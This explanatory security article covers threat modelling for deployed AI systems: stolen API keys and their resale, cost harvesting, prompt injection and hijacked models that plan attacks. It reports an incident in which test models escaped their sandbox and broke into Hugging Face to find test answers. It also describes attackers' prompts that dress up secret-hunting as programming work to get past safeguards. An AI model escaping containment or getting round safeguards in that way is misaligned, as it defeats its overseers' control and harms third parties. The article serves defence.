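# Threat modelling for deployed AI systems that attackers take over rather than steal data from

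## What a threat model is, and what changes when the AI system is the prize

A threat model is a structured account of what a defender protects, who might attack it, how the attack could happen, and what the defender does about it. Software teams write one while they design a product, and security staff revise it as the product and its attackers change. The things a defender wants to protect are called assets, and for decades the main asset was usually data, such as customer records, card numbers, designs and passwords. A deployed AI system, meaning a trained model that an organisation runs for its staff or customers, also holds data. But it runs on expensive computing power too, it often has permission to send email or run code, and its users tend to believe its answers. An attacker may want the computing power, the permissions or the users' trust, and not want the data at all.

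Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes AI as both a tool for attackers' operations and a high-value target. Its examples of AI as a target include criminals who break in through AI software and then try to move into the wider network to carry out ransomware and extortion. These criminals use the AI software as a way in, whereas the less familiar problem is an attacker who stays in the AI system and uses it for their own purposes.

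### Four questions and three properties

*Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) sets out the questions that organise most modern practice. A team starts with "What are we working on?" and moves on to "What can go wrong?" The third question is "What are we going to do about it?" and the last, once the work is finished, is "Did we do a good job?" Adam Shostack, a consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, refined the wording between 2006 and 2014 and objects to paraphrase. "What are we building?" would lead a team to analyse the whole product, including finished parts that are expensive to change, whereas "working on" lets the team analyse only its current work. "What can go wrong?" avoids an argument over what counts as a threat, and people with no security training can answer it. "What are we going to do about it?" allows a team to reduce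 a risk, remove it, pass it to someone else or accept it. For example, a company that photographs identity cards at sign-up and never looks at them again may do best to remove the risk by no longer taking the photographs.

The last question covers both the effectiveness and the efficiency of the work. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a group of practitioners softened it to whether the team did "a good enough job". Shostack accepts that this wording suits beginners but worries that it draws attention away from the long run, because "enough" is hard to define.

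The bias towards data comes from how people answer these questions, not from the questions themselves. The three properties by which security people usually judge a system show how it arises. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to read something can read it. Integrity means that information, and the behaviour of the system handling it, change only in ways that entitled people intend. Availability means that those people can use the system when they need it.

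An imaginary retailer has a customer database and a help chatbot. When asked what they are working on, the security team draw the database. When asked what can go wrong, they answer that somebody could copy it. So they encrypt the records, limit who may query them and set an alarm for large outbound transfers, and they judge their success by whether any records have leaked. These steps are all sensible, and nearly all of them protect confidentiality. That priority is justified here because the retailer can restore a corrupted file from backup and restart a crashed server, but it cannot make a copied record secret again.

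Now suppose that an intruder finds the chatbot's API key, a secret string that lets software use a paid service at the owner's expense, and uses it to run private jobs all weekend. No customer records leave the retailer's systems, so the transfer alarm never sounds and the team still meets the retailer's measure of success. The chatbot keeps answering customers, and the retailer first notices a problem when the invoice arrives.

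Defenders have already dealt with attackers who want to use a system rather than steal its data. A botnet is a collection of hijacked computers or household devices that one operator directs together, typically to send spam or flood a website with traffic. The operator does not need the files on those devices. In covert cryptocurrency mining, an intruder uses someone else's servers to earn cryptocurrency, and the victim pays the electricity or cloud bill. Other intruders bring little or no malware and work through administrative tools the victim has already installed, because commands from a trusted tool look routine. These precedents cover the misuse of computing power and permissions fairly well, but they offer less guidance on systems that users rely on to decide what to believe.

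### What an attacker can reach

A deployed AI system has at least seven parts that an attacker might get hold of, and each of them buys something different.

| Part | What it is | What control of it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Access credentials | Keys, passwords and login tokens for using the model | Use of the model at the owner's expense and in the owner's name |
| Serving hardware | The processors and servers that run the model | Computing power for any job, and a view of the data passing through |
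| Weights | The numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds | The power to change the model's behaviour for every user at once |
| System prompt | The operator's standing instructions, which the model receives before any user speaks | The power to redirect every later conversation without touching the model |
| Memory | Notes and past exchanges that the system keeps between sessions | Influence over later sessions, after the attacker has gone |
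| Connected tools | Email, databases, code execution and other services | The ability to act with the system's permissions |
| Text it reads | Web pages, documents, messages and tool results | A chance to plant instructions that the model follows as if its operator or user had given them (prompt injection) |

Anyone who can send an email or edit a web page may be able to reach the text in the bottom row. Weights are usually much better defended, unless the owner has published them.

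The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, which covers only part of this subject. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition, lists four kinds of control that an attacker of a generative model might have: over some of its training data, the queries it receives, the outside resources it reads, and its parameters. It has no separate entries for stolen credentials or hijacked hardware, which are not specific to machine learning, because it covers only attacks that exploit machine learning's statistical, data-based nature. That boundary is reasonable for a taxonomy but poor for a defender, who has to deal with the consequences of both kinds of attack.

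The table includes text because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses in applications built on these models to that fact. The consequences can be more serious for an agent, which is a model connected to tools so that its output causes actions. The model's output selects a tool, the tool's result goes into the next prompt, and the cycle repeats. A sentence that an attacker planted in a document at one step can therefore determine which tool the agent calls at the next.

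### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of failure long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells "a nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, which turns programmers' code into something a machine can run, sat in a directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The company had also given the compiler a licence to write to files in SYSX, so that it could record statistics there on how people used the programming language. The billing file was in the same directory, and one user learned its name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had a licence to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing file, and the billing information was lost.

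That request would have failed on the user's authority alone. It succeeded because the compiler had two authorities, the user's for writing the user's output and its own for writing the statistics, and, as Hardy explains, had no way to keep them apart. The obvious fixes do not work. Blocking writes to other people's directories would stop users who have good reasons to send output there. Blocking writes to SYSX might stop someone with legitimate access from putting a file in it. A list of sensitive files would need a new entry every time someone created a sensitive file. Tymshare's engineers added a command that let a program "switch hats" between its two authorities, but they soon found programs that needed more than two.

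Hardy preferred a design in which programs hold capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file. A user who has no right to write to the billing file can't give the compiler a capability for it, because they don't have one.

The company in this story lost a file's integrity and availability, but nobody read anything secret. A threat model that covered only leaks would have included neither loss.

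Like the compiler, an email assistant gets its permissions from its owner, and a stranger's message can supply the target. The assistant is harder to protect because the compiler received the file name in a field meant for file names, while a language model receives its owner's orders and the stranger's text as one sequence of words. Hardy's remedy therefore suits the assistant's tools better than the model itself. For example, a designer can withhold permission to forward mail during a task that only requires reading it, which limits the harm a malicious message can do. Vassilev and colleagues similarly suggest that designers assume prompt injection is possible, divide the work among models with different permissions, and let those models interact with untrusted sources only through well-defined interfaces.

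Not every takeover involves a confused deputy. When somebody uses the retailer's stolen key, the provider's server wrongly identifies that person as the retailer. Better permissions inside the chatbot would not have helped, because the server did not mix up two people's authority.

### Repurposing, and where the term stops

Repurposing means making a deployed AI system serve an attacker's ends instead of, or alongside, its owner's. The system must be in service, and the attacker must be directing it or profiting from it without the owner's authority for that use. The system must also do something for the attacker, such as compute, act or answer, rather than only give up information. An attacker can leave the normal service running, which gives the owner less reason to look.

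NIST's previous edition (NIST, 2024) used almost the same word when it added a fourth attacker goal, abuse violation, to the familiar availability, integrity and privacy (privacy roughly takes the place of confidentiality in the older list). In an abuse violation, an attacker "repurposes a GenAI [generative AI] system's intended use to achieve their own objectives". The examples were hate speech, media that incites violence against particular groups, and material for cyberattacks.

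The March 2025 edition renames the abuse category "misuse enablement" and redefines it to cover only attackers who deliberately get round technical restrictions that the owner has placed on the system's use, such as safety training or the system prompt. It also broadens the integrity category. NIST had described integrity violations as threats that make a system untrustworthy, with wrong summaries and disinformation as the main examples. Vassilev and colleagues include forcing a system to produce output that "aligns with the attacker's objective", and they name both exploiting users' trust and hijacking an agent to do the attacker's task instead of, or in addition to, the user's.

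The hijacked agent thus falls under integrity and the jailbroken chatbot under misuse, but plain theft of use fits neither category. An intruder who uses the retailer's key to translate novels defeats no safety restriction, gets accurate output and reads no secrets. Unless the jobs use up the retailer's quota and so harm availability, the loss does not clearly fit any of the 2025 categories, although it did fit the 2024 wording.

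In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) start instead from the purpose for which an organisation deployed an agent. They record this purpose in a profile drawn from company policy, the agent's role and its technical configuration, with policy overriding role and role overriding configuration. They classify a request as malicious if it has an explicit attack objective, such as unauthorised access, data extraction or destruction, regardless of the other criteria. Any other request that fits the profile is benign. A request that does not fit is abusive if someone is deliberately trying to push the agent beyond its purpose, and out of scope otherwise.

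An agent can violate its purpose by calling a tool it has permission to use, so a log containing only authorised actions is weak evidence that the agent served its purpose. If the agent refuses an abusive request, the attack was attempted but did not succeed, because the agent's purpose is intact.

The paper also offers some evidence that knowing an agent's purpose helps a detector. On 887 artificial requests to 35 agents, a classifier that saw the agent's raw configuration scored 45% on macro-F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and averages the result over the four classes. With the profile it scored 79%, and its score on out-of-scope requests rose from 8% to 76%. Language models wrote and vetted those requests to match labels that the researchers' procedure had already fixed, so the figures are better evidence that a classifier can learn the distinction than that real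 attacks will follow it. On more than 10,000 recorded agent runs from an existing benchmark, the profile still helped, but by less (0.949 against 0.897, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect).

Repurposing, as defined here, covers conduct from both of their adversarial classes, including an intruder who uses an agent to cause destruction and someone who only wants free work from it. It can also be a way to steal data, as when an attacker gets an assistant to forward confidential mail. Copty and colleagues leave compromised weights, hosting and configuration out of their threat model, so a defender cannot adopt it, or NIST's list, unchanged and expect to cover all seven parts in the table.

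Four cases test the edges of the definition.

Altering the weights of a running AI system counts as taking it over, but copying them does not. Vassilev and colleagues class unauthorised access to weights as a privacy compromise, which seems right, because the thief has taken data, though unusually valuable data, and the system still serves its owner. Whatever the thief does with the copy happens on the thief's machines. A copy can still help an attacker take over the original later, because full access to a model allows a methodical search for inputs that will steer the original.

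Training a rival model on a system's answers also falls outside repurposing, though less clearly than copying the weights does. The nearest NIST category is model extraction, again under privacy. When a firm buys a million answers to train a competing product, the provider's system is certainly doing work for the firm, and the firm may well be breaking the provider's terms. But the provider would sell each answer to anybody, and the training it objects to happens elsewhere. If the firm sends its questions through stolen accounts, its use of those accounts is repurposing, whatever the answers are for.

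A customer can repurpose a system through their own paid account, without breaking into anything. The owner whose purposes count is the provider, who decided what the system may be used for. A customer who gets the system to attack a stranger's network is repurposing it, because the system is then doing what the provider ruled out. It would count as misuse enablement if the customer had to get past safeguards to do this. This case differs from that of the rival's training data in what the system itself does, though reasonable people could draw the line elsewhere. A customer who innocently asks a travel-booking assistant for help with homework is only making an out-of-scope request.

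The remaining case has no human attacker. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability internally, with some safeguards reduced for the purpose. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models had escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published five days earlier, before the company knew whose models were responsible, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, and no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in late August, traced most of the activity to a research model that the company had never meant to release, and concluded that capable agents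 can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

For Hugging Face, this was a traditional intrusion in which the intruder sought data and took it. At OpenAI, a system departed from its owner's purpose without any outsider's help. Copty and colleagues point to separate research on such drift, which can occur when an agent works for a long time under pressure from its environment. The incident is not repurposing, because neither company's system was serving an attacker's goals. It still belongs in a threat model, because the second question, "What can go wrong?", also covers failures that no attacker caused.

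A commentary in Infosecurity Magazine applies the four questions to the incident and proposes adding "unspecified AI agents" to the list of possible adversaries, because the models picked Hugging Face as a shortcut and not for its own value. This is sound advice for a company like Hugging Face, which may hold a credential or dataset that somebody else's agent could use. For the agent's owner, "adversary" is misleading, because the owner's task is to contain its own system.

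Hugging Face's investigators submitted the intruder's commands to commercial AI models for analysis, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The investigators finished the analysis with a model whose weights are public, which they ran on Hugging Face's own machines.

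## Stolen access to AI models, sold on

Thefts like that of the retailer's chatbot key have happened many times. Security researchers call the offence LLMjacking, which means using someone else's access to a language model, or their computing power for running one, without permission. The cloud security company Sysdig coined the word in May 2024. Security Boulevard's *Novel LLMjacking Attacks Target Cloud-Based AI Models* (2024) describes Sysdig's first case, in which intruders exploited a web framework flaw that had been public since 2021. They took cloud credentials from the server and had a script that checked which of ten AI services the credentials could access. Sysdig's report, reproduced in Malware News' *LLMjacking*, already mentioned attackers selling access while the victim pays.

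That September, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* recorded a tenfold rise in requests during July and estimated that heavy use of an expensive model could cost a victim more than $100,000 a day. Two years later, Google reported the same amount from actual charges.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a US federal court in Virginia over the resale of access to its AI services. In February 2025 it named four of them, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, as members of a network it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft alleges that the network collected Microsoft customers' credentials from public sources, bypassed the AI services' safeguards and resold the access with instructions for making banned images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. According to Microsoft, the network consisted of creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and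 sold them, and users who made the images. If these allegations are true, the trade in stolen access had suppliers and customers as early as 2024.

Some resellers need no stolen key, because organisations that run models on their own servers sometimes leave them open to the internet without a password. Pillar Security studied this with honeypots, decoy systems that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact. Between December 2025 and January 2026, its decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions, about 972 a day. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes the campaign, which Pillar named Operation Bizarre Bazaar. One set of machines scanned for open AI servers, another tested the ones it found, and a marketplace sold access to more than 30 model providers at a discount of 40–60%. The marketplace took payment in cryptocurrency and through PayPal.

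The 35,000 sessions are weak evidence of how much access the marketplace sold. They were attempts against decoys rather than real victims, and by the end of January 60% of the attack traffic came from a separate campaign probing servers that connect models to internal tools. The sessions are better evidence of how quickly attackers find an open server, since attempts began within hours of a server appearing in public scan results.

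The most detailed account of the trade so far is Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November by its threat intelligence group and its incident-response business, Mandiant. Mandiant investigated break-ins that year at financial, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and Asia Pacific. In some cases fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and at some organisations they reached $1 million before the intruders lost access. Duggan points out in *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (2026) that Google doesn't give the number of victims or the total loss, so these are large cases that Google chose to present, not averages. The evidence that the trade is growing is also informal. Jamie Collier, an adviser in Google's threat intelligence group, told journalists in Warsaw that his team had seen only a few such incidents at the start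 of the year and now saw an ecosystem (Infor.pl, *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*, 2026).

### From one credential to a large supply

Most of the intrusions in Google's report began with a stolen cloud credential. Such a credential lets a person or program manage an organisation's rented servers and services, so it can give access to far more than a key for a single model. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes one group of attackers, which Google calls UNC6993. The group entered a cloud server through a misconfigured service account key, a credential meant for a program, and from there reached an AI service. It also ran a fake sign-up portal for a community of model users, where visitors pasted in data that contained an active access token. Such a token shows that its owner has already logged in,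 so the group didn't need a password or the second check that usually follows. Other attackers collected API keys that developers had left in public code repositories.

In October 2026, attackers targeted developer platforms, which host applications for thousands of customers and store the customers' passwords and API keys in settings called environment variables. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) listed nine platforms that had disclosed incidents that month. The security company Wiz, where Read and McCarthy work, later added more. According to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), Wiz has not found a common flaw or enough evidence to attribute all the intrusions to one group.

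One of the nine, the application host Railway, published a detailed account, which iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* summarises. An intruder used a previously unknown flaw to take a credential intended for routine build tasks. An internal system wrongly accepted it and gave the intruder access to Railway's source code. There the intruder found a second mistake and used it to reach a machine that could decrypt customers' variables. The intruder obtained variables from up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000, within roughly a day. Database logs show searches for variables whose names matched AI providers' keys. Railway estimates that unauthorised use of those keys came to $740,000.

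Attackers test a key before using it heavily. The group that harvested keys from public repositories sent requests too small to trigger the owners' alerts. Wiz followed two companies' keys after a breach at one of the platforms and found that someone had tried both within 30 minutes of the theft. Each company would have seen a single request from a home internet address. That address was testing several organisations' keys at once, a pattern visible to a model provider but not to an individual customer.

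The first of these keys then received 14 to 120 calls a day, which Wiz interprets as checks that it still worked. On the fourth day someone made about 800,000 calls with it in 30 hours, and roughly 90% succeeded. The second key appeared after seven days in what looked like a reseller's pool, and one address made about 1.7 million calls with it in 13 hours. More than a million succeeded despite the owner's restrictions on the key.

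Intruders with a stolen cloud credential can also expand their access. UNC6993 tried to create more API keys and switch on AI services in its victims' accounts, and it quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google's report on another attacker, who signed victims up to pay-as-you-go agreements and chose premium models. To get around providers' limits on how many requests an account may send in a given time, this attacker kept creating and deleting short-lived service accounts, a method Google calls "burn and rotate". A third attacker used a flaw in LiteLLM, software that routes requests to different models, to turn ordinary access keys into administrator credentials.

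Google had described a more elaborate case in September. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* recounts how an intruder entered a company's cloud account using a token a developer had accidentally exposed. The intruder switched on an AI service, requested a larger quota of graphics processors and ran several big computing jobs at the company's expense. To keep access, the intruder created a service account with editing rights and exported its key. In another of Google's cases, the intruders disguised such an account as an internal cost-reduction tool.

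### The resellers and their prices

Google uses the term "LLM Mixer" for a middleman's gateway that pools stolen access from many victims and sells it to subscribers. According to Clubic's *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients*, a subscriber sends a request to the Mixer, which forwards it to the model with a victim's key and passes the answer back. The subscriber pays the Mixer, and the provider bills the victim. The gateway also meters each subscriber's use and hides where the requests came from.

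The thief and the reseller may be different people. In one investigation, Google saw two groups working together, one breaking into companies and the other making money from the access. The roles can also merge. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a campaign that Amazon disrupted in November, in which AI agents stole keys, graded them and used them to pay for their search for more.

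Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys*, from February 2025, describes buyers who make sexual images, students who write essays, and users in Russia, Iran and China who could not get ChatGPT legally. Railway suspects but has not established that its customers' keys went to buyers who wanted to train a competing model on the model's answers. Some attackers keep the access and use the models to direct further attacks.

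A Mixer called Jet Night advertised unlimited use of the most advanced models for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google concludes that the service could make a profit only with stolen keys.

An honest reseller would collect a fixed fee but pay its supplier for every request. One attacker who supplied Jet Night with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in costs. Covering that bill would take almost 17,000 monthly subscriptions at $60 each. A low price alone would not prove that a reseller uses stolen keys, because it might be pooling free trials, losing money to attract customers or quietly supplying a cheaper model than it advertised. But Google traced stolen keys to the service, and Jet Night announced several outages on its Telegram channel, which would be consistent with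 victims finding the intrusions and revoking their keys. Le Café du Geek's *LLMjacking* rightly notes that Jet Night's dependence on stolen keys remains an inference by Google's analysts.

Resellers have to choose how quickly to use each key. The proxies Dark Reading described spread their customers' requests over dozens or hundreds of credentials so that no owner received an unexpectedly large bill. One held 55 keys for the Chinese developer DeepSeek alone. The attacker who supplied Jet Night used stolen access much faster. Slow use keeps a key working for longer, but a reseller who expects the owner to revoke it soon has reason to use it fast.

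### When the bill itself is the aim

In May 2026 the security company CrowdStrike observed an even faster burst of requests, which Shivam describes in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*. The intruder held a long-lived access key for a cloud account but at first could not reach the AI models. They obtained temporary credentials, raised their permissions and completed the provider's access requirements through the administrative console. They then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, or about 1,700 a second, before the provider throttled them. CrowdStrike did not report the final bill.

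The requests varied in length and went to several models in several regions, so CrowdStrike thinks that many came from a reseller's customers. It has a separate category, Cost Harvesting, for attackers who push a victim's AI service beyond normal use to cause financial harm, which requires neither customers nor any use for the answers.

CrowdStrike classifies the attack techniques it observes using ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the non-profit MITRE maintains. In the year to June 2026, 8% of the ATLAS techniques it observed were "impact" techniques, which cause the final damage. Cost Harvesting was the most common impact technique. These figures do not measure how many companies lost money or how much they lost.

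The distinction depends on the attacker's motive, which the owner can't tell from the bill. The attacker in Google's "burn and rotate" case watched the victim's billing page to follow the financial impact. The aim could have been to do harm, or only to judge how much longer the access was likely to last. The owner has to stop the requests in either case, but a reseller who loses one key will probably move to another victim, whereas someone with a grudge may come back.

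### What late detection costs

The Jet Night case allows a rough calculation. Nearly $1 million in just under eight hours is about $125,000 an hour. If the rate is constant,

loss = hourly rate × (time to notice + time to cut off access).

An owner who receives an alert after 15 minutes and immediately revokes the key loses about $31,000. If finding and revoking the right key takes another hour, the loss rises to about $156,000, so a fast alert helps much less without someone ready to act on it. An owner who notices after a day loses about $3 million.

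A constant rate is a strong assumption, because throttling ended CrowdStrike's burst after two minutes and a reseller's traffic rises and falls with demand. The calculation also assumes that the whole bill came from those eight hours, which press accounts of Google's report imply but do not all state. The $3 million is a projection, well above any loss Google reported.

Two slower cases illustrate the range. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes three developers in Mexico who usually spent about $180 a month on AI services. In February 2026 someone obtained their key and ran up a bill of $82,314 in two days. The account relies on a Reddit post by one of the developers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that an attacker spent three weeks using a key belonging to METR, a non-profit that evaluates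 AI models. A model developer had given METR the credits, so the $600,000 is what they would have cost to buy.

| Case | Reported use | Average per hour | After 15 minutes | After a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys supplied to Jet Night | Nearly $1 million in under 8 hours | $125,000 | $31,000 | $3 million |
| Developers in Mexico | $82,314 in 2 days | $1,700 | $430 | $41,000 |
| METR | $600,000 in 3 weeks | $1,200 | $300 | $29,000 |

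The two slower thefts ran at similar rates, but one was much easier to spot. The theft from the Mexican developers ran at $1,700 an hour and exceeded their usual monthly spending in under seven minutes, so even a crude alert would have worked. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* explains that METR routinely ran large evaluations and was used to odd errors and rate limits, so an extra $1,200 an hour did not stand out. An alert therefore has to compare spending with what is normal for that key. That comparison will not work well for a key with heavy and irregular use, so such a key may need a tighter limit.

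The number of calls is not a reliable measure of cost. Calls in the Jet Night case averaged about $2 each, which suggests long requests to expensive models. Wiz estimates that usage of the two stolen keys in its case cost more than $100,000 at list prices, or roughly six cents per successful call.

Collier calls LLMjacking the new version of covert cryptocurrency mining, but a stolen key can run up costs much faster. A miner has to run software on machines the victim owns or rents, and earns more only by adding machines. The victim can notice this because those machines run hot, slow down or appear in an inventory. A model provider's hardware is already running, so someone with a stolen key can reach a very high rate of use within minutes without affecting the victim's own computers. Google's researchers, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, draw the same contrast between gradual consumption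 and sudden spikes.

One advantage of mining for criminals is that anyone will buy the coins, whereas criminals selling access to a model must find a customer before somebody revokes it. The Mixers solve that problem, which is why Google expects criminals to come to prefer LLMjacking.

### Noticing it and limiting it

Data-loss monitoring misses simple LLMjacking for the same reason that the retailer's transfer alarm never sounded. The attacker sends their own questions directly to the provider, so the traffic need not cross the victim's network, and each request carries a valid credential. Shivam explains that unusual patterns of use give the attacker away, such as a sudden increase in requests, an unfamiliar region, a model the organisation never uses or activity in the middle of the night. Data monitoring can still help when the attacker also looks for data. One of the intruders Mandiant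 investigated also searched the victim's databases for passwords and sensitive columns, and the same cloud credential would work for both the searches and the LLMjacking.

Services that a company has switched off can be just as exposed. In several of Mandiant's investigations, the AI services were off until the intruder turned them on. "Off" in a cloud account usually means that nobody has enabled the service yet. The account already has a payment method, and any identity with sufficient permission can change the setting. Infor.pl concludes that a company that uses no language models can still receive a bill for them. A team answering Shostack's first question, "What are we working on?", could easily miss this risk because it would have no reason to include a service its product does not use.

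The remedy, as Google recommends, is to deny permission to enable AI services except where someone needs it, and to treat any unexpected activation as a serious security incident. An activation alert can also come earlier than a spending alert, before the first expensive request.

For services in use, a hard spending limit caps the loss however late the owner notices. At the Jet Night rate, an intruder would reach a $5,000 limit in less than two and a half minutes. A warning that only sends an email does not cap the loss, and it may come late if it relies on billing data, which cloud providers often update hours after the use. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) lists Google's recommendations, which include spending caps, separate quotas for each model, and keys restricted to particular models and amounts of use. METR could not have followed this advice because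 it had no way to cap its free-credit keys.

A hard limit also means that the retailer's chatbot stops answering customers when an intruder uses up the monthly allowance. Someone who only wants to do damage can cause that outage deliberately. Separate keys and limits for each application reduce the problem, because an attacker who exhausts one allowance leaves the others intact.

Short-lived credentials would have helped in both of the cases Wiz followed. The thieves tested the two keys within half an hour but waited four and seven days before using them heavily, and keys that lasted only a day would have expired by then. In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, Dan Moore of the identity company FusionAuth recommends short-lived credentials in place of permanent keys. Expiry protects much less against an intruder like UNC6993, who tries to create new keys from inside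 the account. The owner then has to find and remove whichever identity issues the keys, including any account the intruder has added.

Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, protects the consoles where people manage these accounts. Google recommends a phishing-resistant form. Multi-factor authentication does not protect an API key that a program uses without logging in, or a session token that an employee has already pasted into a fake portal.

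Railway's customers had entrusted their keys to another company, whose mistakes exposed those keys. Limits on each key would still have reduced the damage. Northflank, another breached platform, told customers after learning of its incident to assume that every stored variable had leaked and to replace their credentials.

Victims do not always have to pay the full amount invoiced. After the Railway breach, Amazon and Google began issuing refunds under their fraud policies, OpenAI considered claims case by case, and OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, enforced its no-refund terms. Railway promised to cover whatever the providers did not. At first, Google told the Mexican developers that customers are responsible for securing their own credentials. The developers feared that paying even a third of the bill could bankrupt them.

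## Hijacked models and servers used to attack others

A company whose key ends up with a reseller usually loses money, and often that is the only harm. But the person using the stolen access may be attacking someone else. That attacker may use the company's computing power, launch the attack from its network address, or plan it with a hijacked model, and the people harmed most may have no connection to the company.

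### A stolen model that plans the break-in

An attacker can run an agent's tools on their own computer while a model on someone else's server chooses each step. That server only has to answer the attacker's requests and never contacts the target. Most AI software accepts requests in OpenAI's API format, so one program can use almost any open server and switch to another if the first becomes unavailable.

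In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec captured the instructions for such an agent. Its researchers Priti More and Susmit Yenkar had set up a honeypot that looked like an unprotected AI service, and they published the results in October. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, the decoy logged more than 127,000 external requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were attempts to find model servers, use stolen API keys or locate configuration files. In one much more elaborate request, the senders, apparently expecting a live model, included their agent's entire working prompt.

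The prompt told the model to look for targets, break in through widely used web software, take databases and passwords, and set up cryptocurrency mining on the machines it reached. The agent could take up to 100,000 steps without anyone's approval. The request defined about 74 tools, far more than the prompt's summary listed, and some were for controlling a botnet. Part of the text was meant to get a commercial model past its safeguards by presenting the search for secrets as ordinary programming work. A day later, a request from a different address asked the model to decode a script that would have installed a miner, apparently on camera servers.

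The decoy executed none of this, so Symantec observed the requests but did not observe a model planning an attack or a victim losing data. A tool definition only describes a tool to the model, so the 74 definitions do not establish that the operators had 74 working tools. The 100,000 steps were a limit set in an instruction and do not show how long any agent ran. At ten seconds a step, an agent would need about eleven and a half days to reach that limit, and the operators would have to keep access to the stolen server throughout or keep replacing it. The study is good evidence of what the operators wanted from a stolen model, but it does not show how often they succeeded.

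At the six cents per call that Wiz estimated for its two stolen keys, 100,000 calls would cost about $6,000, which helps explain why the attackers wanted to steal access to a model. An operator who uses other people's models avoids that cost, stays anonymous and need not worry about a provider closing the account.

Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three operators who used the company's decoy servers to supply the model for their own software between March and May 2026. Two ran automated penetration-testing frameworks, which imitate an intruder to find a system's weaknesses. The third used OpenAI's Codex agent with a persona meant to suppress refusals. On 12 June, Sysdig observed another attacker using exposed model capacity for an automated hacking tool. Sysdig also cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed servers in more than 130 countries running Ollama, a program for hosting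 models on one's own machines. That total overstates what an attacker can use, because many of the servers probably run small models that are unlikely to coordinate dozens of tools well.

Attackers have also used at least one of these frameworks in real intrusions. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) lists HexStrike AI, which one of Zenity's operators was running, among the tools Google's analysts saw attackers use. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using another framework, ARTEX, against finance, government, healthcare and energy organisations since at least August. Neither finding shows whose models the attackers were using.

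The owner of an open server gets fewer warnings than someone whose API key has been stolen. A company that runs a model on its own hardware is not billed for each request, so a spending alert would not catch the intruder. The signs are busy processors and slower answers, which staff could easily attribute to ordinary demand.

### Working from the victim's cloud

A hijacked cloud account can also supply servers and a respectable network address. In the second quarter of 2026, Mandiant investigated an intruder, probably after money, who had broken into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and set up a group of cooperating agents there. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the intruder built the system from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written playbooks. The agents scanned for vulnerable systems, fixed technical problems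 as they arose and switched between network addresses, all without an operator. They stole thousands of credentials from third parties.

The campaign, including planning and building, took less than six hours. A complaint that reached the cloud account's owner the next morning would have arrived after it ended. The traffic came from the owner's own addresses, so it looked legitimate to the receiving systems, and blocking addresses with a bad reputation would not have stopped it.

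When Google reported the campaign in September, it said it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets, but by November it had. On a server that an attacker had left exposed, its analysts found a system that compared versions of popular web applications from before and after a patch, looked for the flaw the patch had fixed, then wrote and launched an exploit without human involvement. The server also held data stolen from victims. Google treats this as an automated attack rather than a hijacking of AI, but the same software could run just as well on a stolen key. The analysts noted that such frameworks currently "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch, though they expect that to change.

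Attackers can also use stolen credentials to launch further attacks. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes a separate server on which an attacker was sorting and checking more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including API keys for cloud and AI services. Each working cloud key could give the attacker another account to scan from.

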